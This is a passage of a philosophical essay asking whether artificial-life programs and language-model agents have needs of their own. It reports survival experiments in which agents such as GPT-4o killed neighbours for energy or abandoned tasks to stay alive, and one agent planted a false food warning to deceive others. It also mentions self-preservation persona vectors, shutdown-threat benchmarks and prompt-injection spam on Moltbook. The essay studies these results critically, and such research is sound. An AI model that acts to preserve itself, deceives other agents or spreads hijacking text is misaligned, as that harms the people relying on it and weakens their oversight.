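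The reaper is a better case for precariousness, because errors can hasten a program's removal. A program's continued existence therefore depends partly on how well it acts.

I think this falls short of what enactivists mean, whether or not the reaper is artificial, because a program's survival depends on avoiding errors only through the reaper's rule, not through the program's own organization. In Tierra 5.0, a user can set the reaper to kill programs at random. Errors then no longer affect when a program dies, although each program still executes its code as before. To free a bacterium from having to repair its membrane, we would have to change how the bacterium itself works.

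By default, an Avida organism dies when a newborn takes its cell, and none of its actions keep its parts from decaying. The version with stored energy comes closer to meeting the enactive conditions, but its organisms, like the robot tortoises, spend their energy on acting rather than on repairing themselves.

### Noticing danger

In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands describe the enactive concept of adaptivity as actively monitoring, evaluating and regulating one's own states. The Tierran ancestor tests only whether it has finished copying. It doesn't check its place in the reaper's queue or count its errors, so it behaves the same whether it is at the bottom of the queue or next to be removed.

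The Avida organisms that evolved to sleep when their resource was absent are the strongest counterexample, since they were responding to a real danger. However, they sensed the resource or the time, not the state of their own energy store. An organism that was nearly out of energy would respond to the same signal in the same way as one with plenty. The simulated protocell discussed earlier has a similar defect, since its swimming depends on the food around it and not on its own metabolism.

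Somebody could easily add an instruction to Tierra that reports a program's place in the queue. If programs then evolved to execute one of the two helpful instructions whenever they neared the top, they would be detecting and counteracting a threat to their survival. Most enactivists would presumably still deny them norms of their own, because the programs would be regulating their place in the reaper's queue and not a process by which they produced themselves. If so, the enactive verdict depends much more on the lack of self-production than on the failure to monitor the queue.

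Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues also question what monitoring adds. If an organism evaluates its condition by ordinary mechanisms, it is hard to see why those mechanisms should amount to a mind. If evaluation requires something more, enactivists have to explain where it comes from. If ordinary mechanisms are enough, a program could monitor itself as genuinely as a bacterium does.

Both kinds of program arguably meet the remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, because they actively change how they interact with their surroundings. A Tierran program changes where it may write by requesting memory, and an Avida organism changes its energy use by going to sleep.

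| Condition | Tierran program | Avida organism |
|---|---|---|
| Produces and maintains its boundary | No, the operating system guards the block | No, Avida gives each organism separate memory |
| Produces the parts that carry out its processes | No, it builds a copy | No, it builds a copy |
| Would run down without its own activity | No, although errors can hasten its removal | No, although it can run out of energy in one version |
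| Detects and counteracts threats to its survival | No | Partly, in the sleep experiment |
| Actively changes its relation to its surroundings | Arguably | Arguably |

These verdicts count against the programs having needs only if the enactive conditions are necessary for having needs. Meeting the conditions might not be enough to have needs, either. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe theorists who hold to the original theory of autopoiesis and think the apparent goals of living things are an illusion too. On that view, neither a Tierran program nor a bacterium has purposes, even though only the bacterium produces itself.

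### Depending on an environment

The most obvious defense of the programs is that no living thing makes everything it depends on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) responds this way to the complaint that such models rely on machines and code they didn't make. Following Moshe Sipper, he says people often mistake self-replication for building oneself entirely from scratch, which no known organism does. Humans need a mate to reproduce and must get essential amino acids from food, and a virus relies on its host for all of its metabolism and the machinery that replicates it. Hintze compares the software environment in his experiments to the physics and chemistry around a cell, much as Ray did with Tierra's.

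Enactivists don't demand that a replicator build everything, though this answer would be convincing if they did. Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition explicitly allows conditions outside the system to be necessary for the processes inside it, and *Towards Autopoietic Computing* says that operational closure is compatible with taking in energy and matter. Enactivists object when something else maintains a system's *organisation*. A cell takes sugar from its surroundings, but it assembles its own membrane and replaces its own worn-out enzymes.

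Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues make a similar distinction within chemistry. The regular pattern of convection cells that forms in a liquid heated from below lasts only while outside conditions keep heat flowing through it in the right way. An organism also depends on a flow of energy, but it makes many of the structures that control the flow.

A functionalist can still ask where the environment ends and maintenance begins. Cells rely on physics for the forces that gather fatty molecules into a membrane, much as Tierra's organisms rely on the operating system for write protection. If we count those forces as environment but write protection as maintenance, we may just be assuming that software can't qualify.

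I don't think the enactivist has to settle where physics ends. They can ask what happens to a boundary when the thing inside it stops working. When a cell stops working, the forces between fatty molecules remain, but the membrane deteriorates because the cell no longer supplies new molecules. When a program in Tierra stops working, its write protection stays as it was. The result would be the same even if we counted the whole operating system as physics. Other software could still pass this test, since a programmer could write a world in which boundaries failed unless programs maintained them.

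The virus is a harder case, and here the two sides disagree about the example itself. Hintze says that viruses are clearly forms of life. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues say that a virus isn't living, although a sterile organism is, because the sterile organism has its own metabolism. The 45-instruction parasite in Tierra resembles a virus in borrowing the machinery for copying itself. People who already think that a virus needs its host could say the same about the parasite, but an enactivist would reject both claims for the same reason. (Hintze is defending a Darwinian definition of life and not a theory of norms. He also concedes that language models don't build their own boundary.)

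### Social programs as a group

Perhaps we should look for autonomy in groups of programs rather than in individual ones. The 61-instruction programs in Tierra can reproduce only next to others of their kind, so a group of them might have the mutual dependence that a single program lacks. Di Paolo and Iizuka think autonomy can exist at several levels, including social interaction, so the fact that the members are separate programs doesn't by itself rule out an autonomous group.

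The first kind of group is a poor candidate because its programs depend on each other in a chain rather than a closed loop. Each program needs a similar one just before it in memory to catch its jump. In a row of programs A, B and C, C depends on B and B depends on A, but A gets nothing from either. The second social type that Virtual Life describes does better, because the tail of one program and the head of the next together form a template that both use, so each depends on the other.

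However, each of these programs depends on its neighbour's *code*, not on anything the neighbour does. Ray thinks parasites don't distinguish live code from dead, so in principle a social program could go on using a neighbour that the reaper had already removed, until something overwrote the code. The heart and lungs keep each other going, so each stops working soon after the other does. Neighbours in Tierra don't keep each other going in that way, and they don't repair each other.

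In *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, Bich describes organisational closure as a set of interdependent constraints that a system produces internally and uses to control its own production and its exchanges with its environment. A Tierran group has very little such control. The reaper removes its members one at a time, the group has no shared boundary to keep out cheaters, and nothing in the group detects or responds to those that get in.

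Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think that organisms and the ecological networks they belong to both maintain and produce themselves, but that only organisms are autonomous agents. Organisms have a physical border of their own making, closely integrated parts and machinery for heredity. This distinction is a reason not to assume that whatever lets a population persist is something it needs for its own good. A need requires some individual that can be better or worse off. A population of social programs may persist for a long time given conditions such as a supply of free memory and a tolerable mutation rate, but its persistence may consist only in births keeping up with deaths.

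If Tierra's social programs had formed a true collective, its needs might have conflicted with those of its members, as a body's needs can conflict with those of its cells. Nothing about these groups suggests that this happened. When cheaters invade, the members lose offspring, and we can describe the harm without adding a separate loss to the group.

### What software would have to add

Other software was designed to model self-production. Varela, Maturana and Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974, long before Tierra. Froese and Di Paolo trace a tradition of "computational autopoiesis" back to that model, citing Barry McMullin's work. Later researchers extended the model to three dimensions and enabled its cells to move.

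*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes a typical model of this kind, in which simulated chemicals on a two-dimensional grid form a metabolism and a membrane. The metabolism produces the membrane, which would otherwise decay, and the membrane encloses the metabolism and keeps conditions right for it. Researchers can damage an important pathway or temporarily stop a process to see whether the system recovers.

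Tierra and Avida do badly on this test. If mutation changes an instruction in a program's copy loop, no process in that program restores it.

Tierra's rules allow repair, since a program may write to its own block. A program could carry three copies of its code, compare them regularly, and correct any instruction on which one copy disagreed with the other two. If it also corrected the code that did the correcting, it would be maintaining the parts that maintained it. But with Ray's settings, such a program would use a lot of processor time on a rare problem, so selection is unlikely to favour repair.

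Even a program that repaired itself would have a boundary maintained by the operating system. A designer could remove the write protection, so that programs had to keep restoring whatever their neighbours damaged. In VENUS, which had no such protection, two kinds of instruction sustained each other but did not form definite individuals. Ray introduced protection because programs in Core War destroyed one another on contact. This gave him clear individuals that could evolve for billions of instructions, but the programs no longer had to maintain their own boundaries.

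Froese and Di Paolo instead looked at a pattern of interaction as the thing that might produce itself. Their model has two identical components that can move left or right along a line. Each has a three-node neural network and a sensor that switches on only when the two components overlap. The sensor doesn't indicate where the other component is or how fast it is moving. An evolutionary algorithm with a population of 40 ran for 5,000 generations and favoured networks that brought the components into contact as far as possible from where they started.

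In the successful pairs, the two components found each other and travelled in the same direction, swinging back and forth across one another. Froese and Di Paolo then recorded one component's movements and replayed them to the other, starting from the same position. The live component made contact at first, but the two soon passed each other and moved apart. So each component had oscillated only because the other was responding to it, and the oscillations had kept the interaction going.

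A component's network heads towards one resting state without contact and another with it. It never reaches either because the contact keeps changing. Settling into either state would end the pattern, whereas in the protocell, survival was a stable state. Froese and Di Paolo suggest that autonomy in general might depend on this kind of balance between destructive alternatives, but we can't tell from one small model whether it does.

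They still conclude that the model falls short of constitutive autonomy, their term for a system's ability to produce its own identity under precarious conditions. The components existed from the start, and only their oscillation arose within the model. The pair has nothing outside itself to interact with, and it isn't clear that moving along the line affects whether the pair survives as a unit. Their main suggestion is that designers stop treating the things they select as ready-made agents and instead select for conditions in which an agent might form. The Artificial Life conference to which they submitted the paper rejected it, so it is best read as a proposal.

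If somebody followed this advice and produced software that built and repaired both its code and its boundary, enactivists and their allies would probably still disagree about whether it had norms. Di Paolo and Iizuka distinguish a model of autonomy from an instance of it, but they see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, as long as the designer only sets up the conditions and the system does the rest. They also doubt that artificial autonomy requires a fully autopoietic system.

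Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues set much stricter conditions. They argue that only chemistry offers enough variety for a system to make the structures that maintain it, and that a living system has to drive its energy-consuming reactions with energy-releasing ones. The argument from variety seems weak, because programs that rewrite code can produce an enormous range of rules. The argument from energy is stronger, since a program's repairs would use the computer's electricity, but the program would have no part in obtaining or converting it.

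## Language-model agents that must find energy to survive

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, most of it written by people, to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent uses such a model to choose its actions, and usually has a memory and tools. Since 2025, researchers have put these agents into worlds that resemble the version of Avida with stored energy. Actions use up energy, an agent that runs out dies, and in some worlds an agent with enough energy can reproduce.

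Avida's hand-written ancestor could only copy itself, so any useful response to a shortage had to evolve. A language-model agent, by contrast, receives the rules of its world in a prompt, the text the model works from, and can act sensibly on its first turn. Its training text includes many descriptions of people and animals looking for food.

Reproduction also differs from Avida's, in which a daughter inherits its parent's genome, including any mutations. A language-model agent and its offspring normally run on the same model, so reproduction need not change the model. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) compare such populations with Tierra and Avida and suggest that prompts and memory files could serve as the genome, with edits as mutations. Every generation would still share the model's original training, so selection could change what an agent is told about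 itself but not how the model tends to respond.

### Eight models in a Sugarscape-style world

Many of these worlds borrow from Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes the basic version, in which agents on a grid use up sugar at every step and move to the visible cell with the most sugar. Because they follow a fixed rule, their search for food needs no further explanation.

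Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, use a language model to choose each agent's actions. The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to wait and 150 to reproduce, and gains 50 from a food source. Agents can also give energy to their neighbours, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

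The first reproduction experiment used only GPT-4o-mini, with sharing and attacking switched off. Agents reproduced without any instruction to do so, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, the minimum required, though some saved more first. The more energy an agent had on average when it reproduced, the more that amount varied, and Masumori and Ikegami compare this with Taylor's law, a similar pattern in natural populations. The minimum may produce much of the pattern by itself, because an agent that always reproduces at 150 units has a low average and little variation, and only an agent that waits can have more of either.

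In the harshest experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at best roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with the default prompt and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

In a separate experiment, a single agent had instructions to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared or obeyed.

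| Model | Attacked: default / game | Shared: default / game | Obeyed: safe / poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 / 17 | 0 / 17 | 100 / 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 50 / 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 | 100 / 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 / 0 | 83 / 100 | 100 / 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
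| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 83 |

These percentages and their published standard deviations are consistent with six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six with the added sentence. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The fall in obedience is better supported, because three models each went from obeying in all six trials to obeying in two.

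Masumori and Ikegami's summary is stronger than their table. It reports attack rates above 80 per cent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o attacked that often, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. (Their discussion also reverses the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which attacked with the default prompt and stopped when the prompt mentioned a game.)

Refusing to cross the poison may not be disobedience, because an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has a reason to turn back even if it cares only about the task. The models that always obeyed advanced about 6.7 cells on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually killed them on the way.

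### Whether "survival instinct" fits

The models seem to have had different habits for different situations, rather than one survival instinct behind all these results. A single instinct should have led a model that killed to stay alive to avoid the poison too, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, yet it refused the poison in two thirds of its trials.

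"Instinct" also suggests a disposition that evolved because it helped an organism's ancestors. These models were trained on text and on people's preferences about answers, and no earlier agent left more copies by keeping its energy above zero. So on the historical account of function, attacking a neighbour is not *for* survival in the way Avida's sleep loop is.

Masumori and Ikegami claim evidence of "genuine survival instincts" at one point but of "instinct-like" behaviour at another, and they leave open whether the agents have formed goals or are matching patterns. The weaker wording is easier to defend. Some models acted to keep an agent alive, at the expense of a neighbour or a task, without an explicit instruction to survive.

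### TerraLingua and the writing that agents leave behind

*TerraLingua* (2026), from the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world that lasts for many generations. A run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy. An agent loses one unit per step, whatever it does, and regains energy by moving onto food. It dies when its energy reaches zero or after 100 steps, so a population can last beyond step 100 only if its members reproduce.

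All the agents run on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Offspring inherit a set of personality scores, such as openness and dominance, and each score has a 50% chance of mutating. One of the scores is fertility, and a high score means a "strong reproductive drive". So if agents reproduce readily, one reason may be that their prompts describe them as inclined to.

Agents can also create artifacts, which are pieces of text that stay in the world after their creators die. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy these artifacts. Many list the locations of food, some set out plans, and a few announce rules or protest against them. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it hoped to keep others out of its way.

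The main condition had scarce food, and its prompt ended by telling agents that they had no set goal and were free to "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" or do anything else. Seven other conditions changed parts of this set-up. One removed the personality scores, and another charged 10 units for each artifact. The table gives average results for the main condition and the remaining five, with five runs of each. Every run stopped at 3,000 steps, or earlier if the population died out.

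| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No closing remarks about goals | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Closing remarks that urge agents to create | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents cannot perceive existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

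Agents whose prompt urged them to create wrote a great deal, neglected food and hardly ever reproduced. Their populations lasted barely longer than one lifespan. The few sentences in the prompt were enough to override any tendency these agents had to stay alive and reproduce.

Scarcity did not make agents more aggressive overall. Aggression was rare, and individual agents were most aggressive when they could not perceive artifacts. Groups fought most when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* attributes the agents' general friendliness to training that teaches models to cooperate.

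### Measuring open-endedness by reading

Bedau and his colleagues measured open-endedness by counting how long components lasted. *TerraLingua* instead uses a set of Claude models, which it calls an AI Anthropologist, to read the logs after each run. The models score each new artifact from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with everything written before it in the same run, and average five scores. They also judge which earlier artifacts influenced each new one, which gives a family tree. A third measure, complexity, combines four statistics of the text, such as how little it can be compressed and how deeply its sentences are nested.

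Most artifacts scored zero for novelty. In the main condition 0.21 per cent scored above 4.2, compared with 1.06 per cent when food was plentiful. But the main condition produced more complex texts, and its longest lines of descent averaged 175 artifacts, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* concludes that the main condition came closest to open-ended cultural change because agents kept building on earlier work.

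This is reasonable evidence that artifacts accumulate. Lines of descent were shallow when agents could not perceive existing artifacts, as expected if the family trees track real influence. The evidence for open-endedness is weaker, because the runs were short and had no neutral shadow to show how long a line of descent can grow by chance. The scores also depend on what one family of language models rates as new in the writing of another.

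Populations lasted longest when no agent could read the accumulated writing, perhaps because the agents had less to deal with.

### When thinking uses energy

In Masumori and Ikegami's world and in TerraLingua, an agent can deliberate at length without using any more energy. Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charge agents for every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, that they generate. The cost of a call to the model is

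$$C = kTS^{\alpha}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, including those the model spends on reasoning, and $S$ is the size of the model in billions of parameters. With the usual settings, $k=0.015$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 units for a model of size 9. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. As in Avida, the experimenters decide which outputs earn a reward.

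An agent with no energy stops, but a donation can restart it, so "death" here is reversible. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy. Their agents cannot reproduce. The prompt gives staying active as the agents' main motivation, so the study does not test whether they would try to survive without being prompted to.

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the goal they were given. Five agents, each running a different small model, played 30 rounds under two goals. When the prompt told them to maximise their own energy, they never donated. The three smallest models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones used more energy than they gained and always ran out. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, 29 per cent of the Gemma4-E4B agent's actions were donations, and nearly all of the group's donations went to the two larger models. The Gemma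 agent ran out of energy in two of five runs, which never happened to it under the selfish goal.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage jobs for 10 units, which stopped any agent from earning anything from those jobs. Only one agent did this, four times and only under the selfish goal.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) returns to Sugarscape with 100 agents and two resources, sugar and spice. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly. An agent that runs out of either dies, so agents must trade with neighbours of the other type to survive. Because cooperating and staying alive largely coincide, it is hard to tell which of the two an agent is pursuing.

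### Three explanations

Masumori and Ikegami themselves favour imitation as an explanation of these results. They suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models absorb this reasoning by learning to predict the writing. Some of TerraLingua's artifacts are easy to explain this way. One agent, whose world contains no breath, left a note that reads like a story about dying: "Final breath: The journey was short. Farewell."

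Another possibility is that the model infers from the prompt what kind of task it faces. In Masumori and Ikegami's prompt, an agent without energy will "die", and agents can "attack and kill" others "to get their energy". Each turn the agent also sees its age, labelled as steps survived, and a list of those who have attacked it. Most readers would guess from this that the task is a contest for survival. An agent that guesses this may play to win without having any stake in the result, as a chess player does when defending a king.

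Imitation and inference can work together, since a model presumably draws on human writing to guess what a prompt is about. They lead to different actions when a prompt has familiar words but unusual rules. If the prompt included a clear rule that too much energy kills an agent, an agent that merely imitated hungry creatures would keep collecting food, while one that inferred its task from the rules would stop before the energy killed it.

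The third explanation is that the agent's own situation gives rise to a norm. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites enactivists in support of a similar view. Its six agents have access to the internet and a budget that shrinks with every call to a language model. Running out counts as death, which the paper says "makes persistence normative".

The budget is closer to a real need than a number on a grid is, because somebody has to pay for the computing. But an agent that the system never woke would keep its files and its money, so it needs money to act but not to maintain itself. By the enactive standard, it belongs with the robot tortoises rather than the bacterium. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their agents produce themselves. No agent earned enough to cover its costs before its money ran out, and the researchers kept the agents going with an allowance.

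It is also unclear whose survival is at stake in the simulated worlds. When an agent dies, the simulator deletes a record with a name, a position, an energy level and a short memory. The model goes on choosing actions for the remaining agents. In TerraLingua, all agents share one model, so an agent that starves another does no harm to the model that controls them both.

Even if an agent had a norm of its own, that would not explain what it does. Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell has a norm whether it swims towards food or away from it. The third explanation can account for behaviour only if the agent's actual prospects influence what it does by some route other than the words in its prompt.

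### Controls that would separate them

Najarro and colleagues require an emergent result to hold when incidental details of the set-up change. The wording of a prompt is such a detail if the agent's situation drives its behaviour.

The added sentence about a game comes closest to a direct test. With it, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, although energy, death and the gain from killing were the same in both conditions. This fits better with GPT-4o having no genuine instinct, because a model responding to its situation should have attacked as often with the sentence as without it. Masumori and Ikegami think the fall suggests a genuine instinct, because the model was aggressive when it wasn't playing a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro did attack equally often in both conditions, but six trials in each are too few to show much.

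Masumori and Ikegami also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or "attack" alone in preliminary trials. They report similar tendencies, which makes it less likely that the word "kill" caused the attacks. But they give no figures, and the prompt still said that agents die.

TerraLingua included a condition without the prompt's closing remarks, which suggested that agents might survive or fight. Populations lasted nearly as long without these remarks, so the agents did not depend on that suggestion. But the rest of the prompt still described each agent as an "autonomous living being" and included two statements that it could die.

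In OpenLife, the wording changed much more. Masumori and colleagues removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, which came with the software that the agents run on, and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then began many more activities unprompted, but other parts of the system changed during the same period, and the researchers accept that they cannot separate the effects.

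Several studies vary the threat. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares neutral messages with ones that put an agent under pressure, including threats to its existence. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a warning of shutdown changed the behaviour of one model but not of the Claude models. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gave 11 models the same standard prompt and varied the resources available. Such comparisons can show that a threat affects behaviour but not why, because an agent learns of the threat from text, and either imitation or inference would produce a response.

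*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a "persona vector" for self-preservation, a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to that trait. Adjusting the vector changes how often the behaviour occurs. This is evidence that the model has a general disposition and does not work everything out afresh from each prompt. But a model could have learned that disposition from human characters, so the finding is compatible with imitation.

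Three further controls would separate the explanations more sharply. None of these studies reports any of them.

| Control | If agents imitate human text | If agents infer a task from the prompt | If agents respond to their own situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give energy and death neutral names, with the same rules | Survival behaviour weakens | Little change, if the aim is still clear | No change |
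| Never mention death, but still remove agents at zero | Agents may still seek "energy" out of habit | Survival behaviour weakens | It persists, or returns with experience |
| Say that zero is fatal when it is harmless | No change | No change | It fades with experience |

The first control might replace "energy" with "quantity B" and state in the prompt that an agent takes no more turns once B falls below zero. Energy Society does a little of this, since its agents "deactivate" instead of dying, but it also tells them to stay active.

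The last column assumes that agents can discover what happens when their energy reaches zero. An agent cannot learn this from its own removal, but it could notice that neighbours with no energy disappear. Even that would be difficult for Masumori and Ikegami's agents, which keep only three steps of memory.

A population could also learn through natural selection, as Avida's organisms in effect did. An experimenter could let offspring inherit random changes to the model, never mention death in the prompts, and run one world in which running out of energy is fatal and another in which it is harmless. If descendants came to avoid running out only in the first world, neither imitation nor the prompt could explain the difference. Avoiding it would then have a selected function, but that would not settle whether staying alive was good for the agents.

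## Language models that replicate and agent populations outside simulations

An experiment of that kind requires language models whose offspring inherit random changes. Hintze has built some, nearly all of them tiny, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). Most have learned little except one text, which is the model's genome. A computer runs this text as a program that trains a new model to reproduce the same text, so the cycle can repeat.

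### Selection among small models

A language model chooses each piece of its output at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes makes errors when it copies its genome, and these errors are the mutations. In Hintze's first lineage, 43 of 60 offspring over three generations were exact copies, and the errors in the other 17 all broke the program. To find out whether offspring inherit harmless errors, he added text that the computer ignores to the genome. One mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in this text, and all 20 of its children had the same error.

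Hintze then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator. Every model had the same computing budget, $B$. Its own training used up $C$, and each offspring cost a fixed amount $R$, so the number of offspring was

$$k=\max\left(0,\left\lfloor\frac{B-C}{R}\right\rfloor\right)$$

The brackets mean that fractions of an offspring don't count. The next generation was a random draw of 100 from all the offspring. With $B=40$ and $R=1$, in trillions of operations, two mutations took over the population:

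| Genome | Training cost | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more computing resources, so models that carried it had fewer offspring. It spread anyway, because six times as many of those offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Nobody scored the models, which succeeded only by leaving offspring that worked. This was a single population, so the result shows that selection can improve such a replicator, but not how reliably.

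In an earlier experiment, Hintze had chosen parents in proportion to how little computation they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Avida guards against a similar problem by withholding rewards until an organism divides.

Hintze also followed single lineages for longer, choosing the fittest child at each step. One lineage carried a controller for a simple game in which it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. He selected only for the game score, which was perfect by step 107. Another lineage carried a short story that had no effect on selection. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes.

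The lineage with the story did adapt in one respect, since the computation needed to make a copy fell by a factor of more than 20,000. Along the way it lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate one part of a text to another. It could still recite its genome by storing which character belonged in which position. Selection for copying with less computation had removed much of what makes a language model useful for anything else.

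### Why exact copying ends evolution

In a second design, offspring inherited the weights themselves. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, and selected for performance at the same block-catching game. The ancestor handled half the blocks correctly, and its surviving descendants averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage to the copying program built up.

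Twelve populations at that rate survived instead because nearly all their working members had disabled the step that changes the weights. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent.

This change spreads because it gives a model more working offspring. Suppose 80 per cent of an ordinary model's offspring work, while a model that has switched off mutation produces only working offspring. If the two are otherwise equal, the ratio of the second type to the first grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in each generation. Starting as one model in 100, the second type will outnumber the first after about 21 generations.

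Once every member of the population copies itself exactly, no new variants appear. Selection can still favour some existing variants over others, but it stops when only one is left. The population may last indefinitely, but it can't improve or adapt to a change in its world. The non-mutating type wins despite this later loss because its advantage is immediate.

Selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, but Hintze points out that chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the rates above zero. Copying a computer file has no such limit. Tierra and Avida avoided the problem because their mutations came from the surrounding system, where no program could switch them off. Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out.

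On the historical account, the function of disabling mutation was to avoid broken offspring, because that is why it spread. Hintze was looking for adaptation and got its opposite, so this function didn't come from his intentions.

### The cost of copying a larger model

Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, with 0.6 billion parameters. The model is too small to write a working genome, so he trained it to recite one. Its child started with random weights and learned from text the parent generated.

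After the child had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it produced worked, and many were exact copies. It learned its parent's other abilities much less well. After two billion tokens, its margin over chance on seven standard tests was about a third of the parent's. For example, if guessing gives 25 per cent on a test and the parent scores 55, a child at this level would score about 35. It came closest to matching the parent on text that resembled the parent's own output. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more ability, but he measured only one.

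His estimates of the cost are as follows:

| What is copied | Time and cost |
|---|---|
| One child, 2 billion tokens | About two days on a rented data-centre chip (100 to 200 dollars), or three days on a consumer graphics card |
| One child, 10 billion tokens | 10 to 16 days |
| 100 children, 10 billion tokens each | About four and a half years on one consumer graphics card |

Even the better child would be a poor copy. Hintze estimates that it would know about two thirds of what its parent knows, but his preferred projection for the seven tests levels off at 41 per cent of the parent's margin, however long the training. (A straight line fits the same data as well, so that ceiling is uncertain.)

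A capable language model that copies its weight file can therefore replicate with little computation but doesn't evolve, while one that teaches its offspring produces variation but uses a lot of computation and loses much of its ability. Hintze doesn't test a third possibility, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on material that the lineage inherits and changes. He would call this Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, after Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired.

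### Moltbook and a population without births

Najarro and colleagues describe two populations of language-model agents, Moltbook and Spore.fun, as artificial life "in the wild" because the agents deal with real people, websites and markets. They observe that in many such systems the models remain largely unchanged while conventions, shared stories and economic incentives evolve around them. Whether this resembles evolution in Tierra depends on what is inherited, what is scarce and who selects.

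Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, as people do on Reddit. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, and post on the side. The site's homepage once showed more than 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so over a million agents had probably never written one.

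Agents may not have written everything on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database containing millions of the keys agents use to identify themselves. Wiz called Moltbook a network that "any human can control". Even without a leak, a person can tell an agent what to post.

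Agents on Moltbook have no offspring. People create new agents and may copy another agent's settings, but popularity on the site doesn't make an agent reproduce. Text is a better candidate for a replicator, because agents can repeat what they read. Najarro and colleagues report that an archive of the site contains spam and prompt-injection campaigns, in which a text carries instructions meant to take over any agent that reads it. A post that got its readers to repost it would use their computing to spread, much as a Tierran parasite uses its neighbour's code to copy itself.

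*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether agents' posting on Moltbook is meaningfully social or largely an "as-if performance". The answer makes little difference to how texts evolve, because a phrase spreads if agents repeat it, whether or not the repetition is meaningfully social.

Attention on Moltbook is scarce and unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Votes can select among posts, but an agent whose posts everyone ignores keeps running for as long as its operator pays for its computing, and the operator may care only about its work as an assistant.

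### Spore.fun and reproduction through a market

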